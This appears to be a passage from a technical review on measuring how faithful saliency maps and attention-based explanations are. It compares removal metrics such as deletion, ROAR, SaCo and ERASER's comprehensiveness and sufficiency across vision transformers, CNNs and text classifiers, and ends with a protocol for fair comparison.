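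Zhao and Aletras proposed softer versions that delete part of every word's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. For comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80 percent of its vector. This raised diagnosticity to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 for sufficiency. Even 0.529 is poor for a choice between a real explanation and random numbers.

The test assumes that a real explanation is always more faithful than a random one, but some of those tested may not have been. The figures also describe single texts, so a metric with low diagnosticity might still rank methods correctly on average. The figures do not carry over directly to images, where the methods' average scores are often far from those of a random order.

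### Better overlap without better faithfulness

Medical researchers often judge a map by how well it overlaps with a lesion. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether better overlap goes with better removal scores. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients to distinguish three types of tumour. They trained one version normally and trained the other to also keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image changed, so that flipping a scan would flip the map. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either version.

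These are the averages over five ways of dividing the patients into training and test groups:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Share of the map's score inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

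IROF removes whole regions of similar pixels, starting with the region that has the highest average score. Overlap clearly improved. Insertion also improved, but deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between patient groups, about 0.07, so they may be noise. The experiment also used only one attribution method and one random seed.

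The comparison involves two different networks as well as two sets of maps. Consistency training may have made the network rely more on the tumour, which would raise overlap even if the maps were no more faithful than before. The deletion score might likewise be higher because the network copes better with missing pixels. Akter and colleagues did not report scores for a random removal order, which would have helped to separate these effects.

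Their results for pituitary tumours show why low overlap does not necessarily mean the map is wrong. Both networks classified more than 94 percent of these scans correctly, although less than 6 percent of the maps' total score lay inside the tumour. Earlier work showed that a classifier can identify the tumour types in this dataset without seeing the tumours, partly from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. If the networks used those cues, a faithful map would mark areas outside the tumour.

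## Comparing attention-based explanations

Attention maps are built from the attention weights a transformer computes while making a prediction, whereas most other saliency maps come from a separate calculation applied to the trained network. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether this difference makes attention a more faithful explanation of the prediction, and much of the evidence comes from removal tests.

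### From attention weights to a map

A transformer represents each patch or word by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token. The attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$, and the weights then mix the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}} \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

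Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The weights for each token are positive and add up to 1. The layer adds the result $o_i$ to the old token, a step called a residual connection, and then processes each token separately. Several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own weights.

A large attention weight doesn't always mean a large contribution, because the layer multiplies each weight by a value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5.

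The simplest map, raw attention, takes the last layer's weights from the classification token to the patches and averages them over the heads. By that layer, however, the token at each position also contains information from other positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Then they blanked out one word at a time and compared the change in the model's confidence with the attention on that word. These are the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences, for maps computed at each layer:

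| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

**Attention rollout**, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, traces the weights back to the input. It assumes that each layer passes on half of a token unchanged and takes the other half from attention. If $W_l$ is the table of head-averaged weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

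$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The classification token's row of $R$ gives the map. Suppose a model has two layers, two patches and a classification token. In the first layer, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, and the classification token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classification token attends only to patch 1. Raw attention in the second layer gives patch 1 a score of 1 and patch 2 a score of 0. Rollout gives each patch 0.25, because it attributes half of what the classification token took from patch 1's position to patch 2.

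Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each input word. It did slightly better in several layers, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. Researchers therefore rarely use it on images.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the processing between attention layers. Abnar and Zuidema warn that it rests on many simplifying assumptions. Its correlation with gradients was only 0.13 on a sentiment classifier. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, separate from the exact changes in the model's internal state.

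### Weighting attention by gradients

Rollout gives the same map for every class, and it counts attention that lowers a class score as if it raised it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed both problems by combining gradients with LRP relevance scores inside the network. A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the LRP scores with the attention weights themselves, which makes the method much easier to program:

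$$\bar{A} = \text{mean}_h\big(\max(0,\ \nabla A \odot A)\big) \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Here $\nabla A$ holds the derivative of the class score with respect to each attention weight, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the mean runs over the heads. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it in turn. Since $R + \bar{A}R = (I + \bar{A})R$, $R$ is still a product over layers, as in rollout, but with different weights.

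Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.8 on a dog and another puts 0.8 on a cat, and the gradients for the class "dog" are 0.5 and −0.5, respectively. Averaging the two heads' attention gives each animal 0.4. The gradient-weighted rule gives the dog 0.2 and the cat 0. Because this rule discards negative products, it doesn't show that the cat counted against "dog".

### The dispute over attention as explanation

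Jain and Wallace began the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*, which studied text classifiers with an attention layer on top of an encoder, the part of the network that first processes the words. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

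Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one example at a time while keeping the rest of the model fixed. This search did not show that a trained model would ever produce such weights. They proposed stricter tests, including training a whole model to give the same predictions with different attention weights.

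The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is. The weights that a model used are part of its computation even if other weights would have produced the same output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, conclude that attention weights are not faithful in general, probably because the encoder has already mixed the words before the attention layer weighs them. Abnar and Zuidema take the middle position that attention is not an explanation in itself but can offer plausible and meaningful interpretations.

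Most of this early evidence concerns a single attention layer. A vision transformer typically has a dozen or more, so the findings don't carry over to rollout or gradient-weighted maps without new tests.

### Dropping patches instead of painting them over

A tester can remove a patch from a vision transformer's input by leaving out its token. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compare this method, applied to a small vision transformer (ViT-S), with blacking out patches for a ResNet-50. With half the patches missing at random, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few classes that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first.

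The same paper then tested whether removing patches could distinguish good maps from bad ones. For each network, it compared four sets of maps: LIME maps for that network, for a copy trained from another random seed, and for the other architecture, plus random maps. On the ResNet, removing the top-ranked patches changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four sets. On the transformer, its own maps had the largest effect, followed by its copy's maps, while the ResNet's maps and the random ones had little effect.

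This comparison changes the architecture and the removal method together, so it can't show how much each contributes. Two other results suggest that the removal method matters a great deal. The ResNet could also tell the four sets apart after training with half the patches blacked out. In Poolpol and colleagues' tests on breast scans, which used one transformer throughout, Grad-CAM beat a random order by a much larger margin with attention masking than with a black fill. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that its transformer behaved much the same with or without extra training on incomplete images, and concludes that ROAR-style retraining is unnecessary when the tester drops patches.

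When a transformer's patches are painted over, the scores again depend on the choice of fill. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked attribution methods on a vision transformer with nine fills and found deletion as unreliable as on a ResNet-50. Insertion rankings, which had been stable on the ResNet, also varied somewhat.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. They proposed four removal metrics, some of which test why a model chose one class over another, and found consistent trends with black, blur, noise and other fills. The two findings are compatible because an overall trend can hold even when closely ranked methods swap places.

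### Coarse and dense maps

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid, so an attention map has only 196 scores. Chefer and colleagues interpolate this grid to the size of the image. The order of pixels within a patch therefore comes from the interpolation, not from the model. Removing pixels in that order also leaves some patches partly removed, which is another kind of unfamiliar input.

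Attention maps are also dense, because softmax makes every weight positive, and this affects any metric that applies a threshold. Under *JAFAR*'s rule for average drop, an unscaled raw attention map would leave the whole image visible and get a perfect score. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite problem with CAUC, a metric that compares the model's confidence in two classes during deletion. Its threshold works only if most of the map is zero. On dense transformer maps, CAUC may alter only a small part of the salient region, which makes the scores unstable.

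Stretched attention maps are also smooth, which gives them the advantage on ROAR and ROAD that blurring gives to other maps. Comparing them with pixel-level methods such as Integrated Gradients is fairer if the tester first combines the pixel scores within each patch. Signed scores may cancel when added, unlike absolute scores, so results for both are worth reporting.

### Removal scores on vision transformers

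Chefer and colleagues tested their methods on the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set with ViT-Base. They removed from 10 to 90 percent of the pixels and computed the area under the accuracy curve. Together the two papers give these scores, in percent:

| Method | MoRF (lower is better) | LeRF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| Gradients with LRP (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
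| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 |

Partial LRP uses relevance scores only to weight the heads of the last layer. Three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places between the two removal orders: Chefer and colleagues' two methods with each other, partial LRP with rollout, and Grad-CAM with LRP. The rank correlation is still 0.89, far higher than in many of the comparisons on convolutional networks. The evidence that gradient weighting improves on rollout is fairly good here, since both versions beat it in both orders. The two versions differ by less than half a point.

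Both gradient-weighted methods did even better when the maps explained the true class instead of the predicted one. For the 2021 method, MoRF improved from 17.32 to 16.72. Chefer and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps are class-specific. However, the whole gain comes from photographs that the model misclassified, because the two kinds of map are identical on the rest.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) ran a wider comparison in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, covering ten methods, three transformers and three datasets. On the existing removal metrics, random maps did about as well as some published methods and sometimes beat partial LRP or Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method. On every dataset, Integrated Gradients ranked best on all three metrics that remove the most relevant pixels first and worst on the one that removes the least relevant pixels first.

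The random maps may have done well partly because they were so fine-grained. Wu and colleagues gave every pixel its own random score, so removing a tenth of the pixels takes about 26 of the 256 in each patch and disturbs the entire image. Removing pixels according to an attention map takes out whole regions and leaves other patches untouched. A random order of patches would have been a fairer control. Poolpol and colleagues and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* both found that masking or dropping patches in random order does much less damage than following a real map.

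Wu and colleagues' own metric, SaCo, avoids cumulative removal. It splits the pixels into $K$ groups by their rank in the map, usually ten, and fills one group at a time with the image's mean value. Every pair of groups then adds to the score or subtracts from it:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the total map score of group $i$, with the highest-ranked group first. The sign $\sigma_{ij}$ is +1 if filling group $i$ lowers the model's confidence at least as much as filling group $j$, and −1 otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and filling them lowers confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Only the last two groups are in the wrong order, so $F = (0.3 + 0.5 - 0.2)/1.0 = 0.6$. Random maps score about zero.

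Wu and colleagues used SaCo to separate the effects of gradients and of combining layers:

| Attention from | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Using gradients roughly doubles the score, and combining layers adds much less. A 2020 experiment by Chefer and colleagues is consistent with this. Using only the last layer of their method worsened its MoRF score (lower is better) from 17.03 to 18.01, which was still better than rollout's 20.05.

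SaCo's ranking of methods also depends on the number of groups it uses. ATTCAT, which combines attention with gradients and token values, ranked sixth of ten methods with five groups and second with twenty. SaCo fills one group at a time and leaves the rest of the image intact, so it can miss evidence that appears in two groups.

### Comparisons from 2026

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes all 196 patches of each image one by one, setting them to zero. It compares rollout and LRP with two newer methods, AGCAM and its own BiCAM. These are the results on ImageNet:

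| Method | MoRF (lower is better) | LeRF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.205 | 0.474 |
| LRP | 0.174 | 0.514 |
| AGCAM | 0.161 | 0.530 |
| BiCAM | 0.165 | 0.548 |

Which method scores best depends on the removal order, as it did with Chefer and colleagues' two methods. AGCAM has the best MoRF score and BiCAM has the best LeRF score. The difference between the two scores is larger for BiCAM (0.382) than for AGCAM (0.369). Rollout scores worst in both orders.

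Metrics that use the size of the saliency scores can also change how methods rank. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested eight methods on a vision-language model, using ordinary insertion and deletion as well as Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). On MMStar benchmark questions that the model answered correctly, AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, beat rollout on both ordinary insertion (0.560 to 0.541) and ordinary deletion. AttnLRP also beat rollout on MAS deletion, but rollout won on MAS insertion by 0.403 to 0.389. The paper's own method came first on all four tests.

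Attention-based methods are harder to compare across architectures, because many newer transformers don't produce the weights that rollout needs. Swin computes attention only within small windows, and EfficientViT uses attention without the usual softmax. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers, in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and could compute rollout on only one of the transformers. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to the transformers.

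*HiLRP* (2026) likewise found that each of 14 earlier methods failed on at least one family of networks. Its main comparison checks whether the highest-scoring point lies on the object, which tests plausibility. Even on the two plain vision transformers where rollout works, rollout scored 0.64 and 0.48, while a method using gradients of attention scored 0.74 and 0.86.

Both papers also report that Faithfulness Correlation barely separates the methods on these networks. This popular metric removes random sets of pixels, much as $\mu$Fidelity does.

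### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and recursive ROAR

The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues made comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two tests that Zhao and Aletras later examined, standard for text. If $m(x)$ is the model's confidence in its prediction for the full text $x$, and $r$ is the set of words that an explanation selects, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

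The text $x \setminus r$ is the original without the selected words. If confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the selected words and 0.85 with those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For explanations that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. Wu and colleagues use the name "comprehensiveness" differently, for a metric that removes the least important parts.

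ERASER covers seven datasets. The baseline models have a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which in most cases reads the output of BERT, a transformer for text. These are the results for film reviews and for FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check:

| Scores from | Films, compr. | Films, suff. | FEVER, compr. | FEVER, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
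| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On FEVER, attention was hardly better than random. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency in five. LIME did best on both tests in most datasets, though it learns its scores by removing words, which gives it an advantage on these tests. In most datasets, including film reviews, attention matched the words people marked better than the other methods did, which supports the view that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

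Deleting words still produces unnatural text, and ROAR's retraining can mislead when the text is redundant. To address the redundancy, Madsen and colleagues' recursive ROAR (2022) computes a new explanation after each round of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues had thought would take too much computation at their scale. If the first round removes "awful" from a bad review and the new model relies on "dreadful" instead, its explanation should mark that word, so the next round removes it too. The recursive score measures an attribution method's performance across a series of models, so it can't establish whether the original map was right.

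### The human rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal show how far these tests can disagree in their January 2026 study, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They used 3,146 cases, half with violations, and the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

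They compared two techniques that extract passages from a case. MaRC learns a mask for each text, while ISR tries seven scoring methods, including attention, and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores below are rescaled so that higher is better for both:

| Technique | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |
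| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 |

MaRC clearly scored best on both. Under ROAR, however, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention did best, even though it had scored below random on comprehensiveness.

Namazov and colleagues ran ROAR to rule out differences in extract length. Length is unlikely to explain MaRC's lead, because ISR selected more text, about 570 tokens per case against MaRC's 519. A more likely reason is that MaRC's training objective includes both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. ISR's selection rule resembles only comprehensiveness, and ISR did well on that test but not on sufficiency.

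ROAR may also favour attention because Namazov and colleagues ranked words by their signed scores. This puts methods with negative scores at the same disadvantage as in Hooker and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't affect attention, whose weights are never negative. Ranking by absolute score would show whether attention keeps its lead.

A legal expert read extracts from ten cases and found that nine of ISR's ten sets and seven of MaRC's neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to infer one. Many extracts were sentence fragments. These are poor explanations for a lawyer, but a classifier may rely on such fragments, so the expert's judgment can't show which technique is more faithful.

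### A protocol for a fair comparison

These results suggest a procedure for comparing attention-based maps with each other and with other methods:

1. Explain one trained model at a time, with the same images, target class and patch grid for every method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer with rollout had less than half the deletion score of either family of convolutional networks, which used other maps. The result may be due to the network, the map or both. Maps that are the same for every class, such as raw attention and rollout, need a separate ranking from class-specific ones, or the test will partly measure class-specificity.

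2. Drop the patches, and repeat the test with at least one painted fill. Dropping avoids predictions such as "crossword puzzle" that come from the fill. The repeat guards against a result that depends on how this particular model reacts to missing tokens.

3. Remove patches in both orders and publish both scores. Integrated Gradients can look like the best method or the worst if a paper reports only one, and a difference between the two scores hides the conflict.

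4. Include a random order of whole patches and random maps as smooth as the real ones. The random order shows how fragile the model is, and the smooth maps show how much of a good score comes from removing connected regions. Blurring each real map and testing it again is a further check. If most maps improve, the metric may be rewarding smoothness.

5. Use several architectures, and train each from several random seeds. A single network can't show whether a ranking belongs to the methods or to that network. Differences between seeds also show how much variation to expect before blaming the architecture. Where rollout is undefined, the table should say so, and averages should cover only the networks on which every method works.

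6. Report how well the rankings agree, along with the average scores. Three architectures, three seeds, two removal methods and two orders give 36 rankings. Comparing those that differ in only one setting, such as the 18 pairs that differ only in removal method, shows which choices change the outcome. The share of images on which one method beats another is also useful, since a method can win on average and lose on most images.

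It also helps to fix these settings before looking at any scores, to prevent the cherry-picking that Blücher and colleagues warn about. Methods that optimise a removal score, such as MaRC, should be evaluated on at least one test they were not optimised for.
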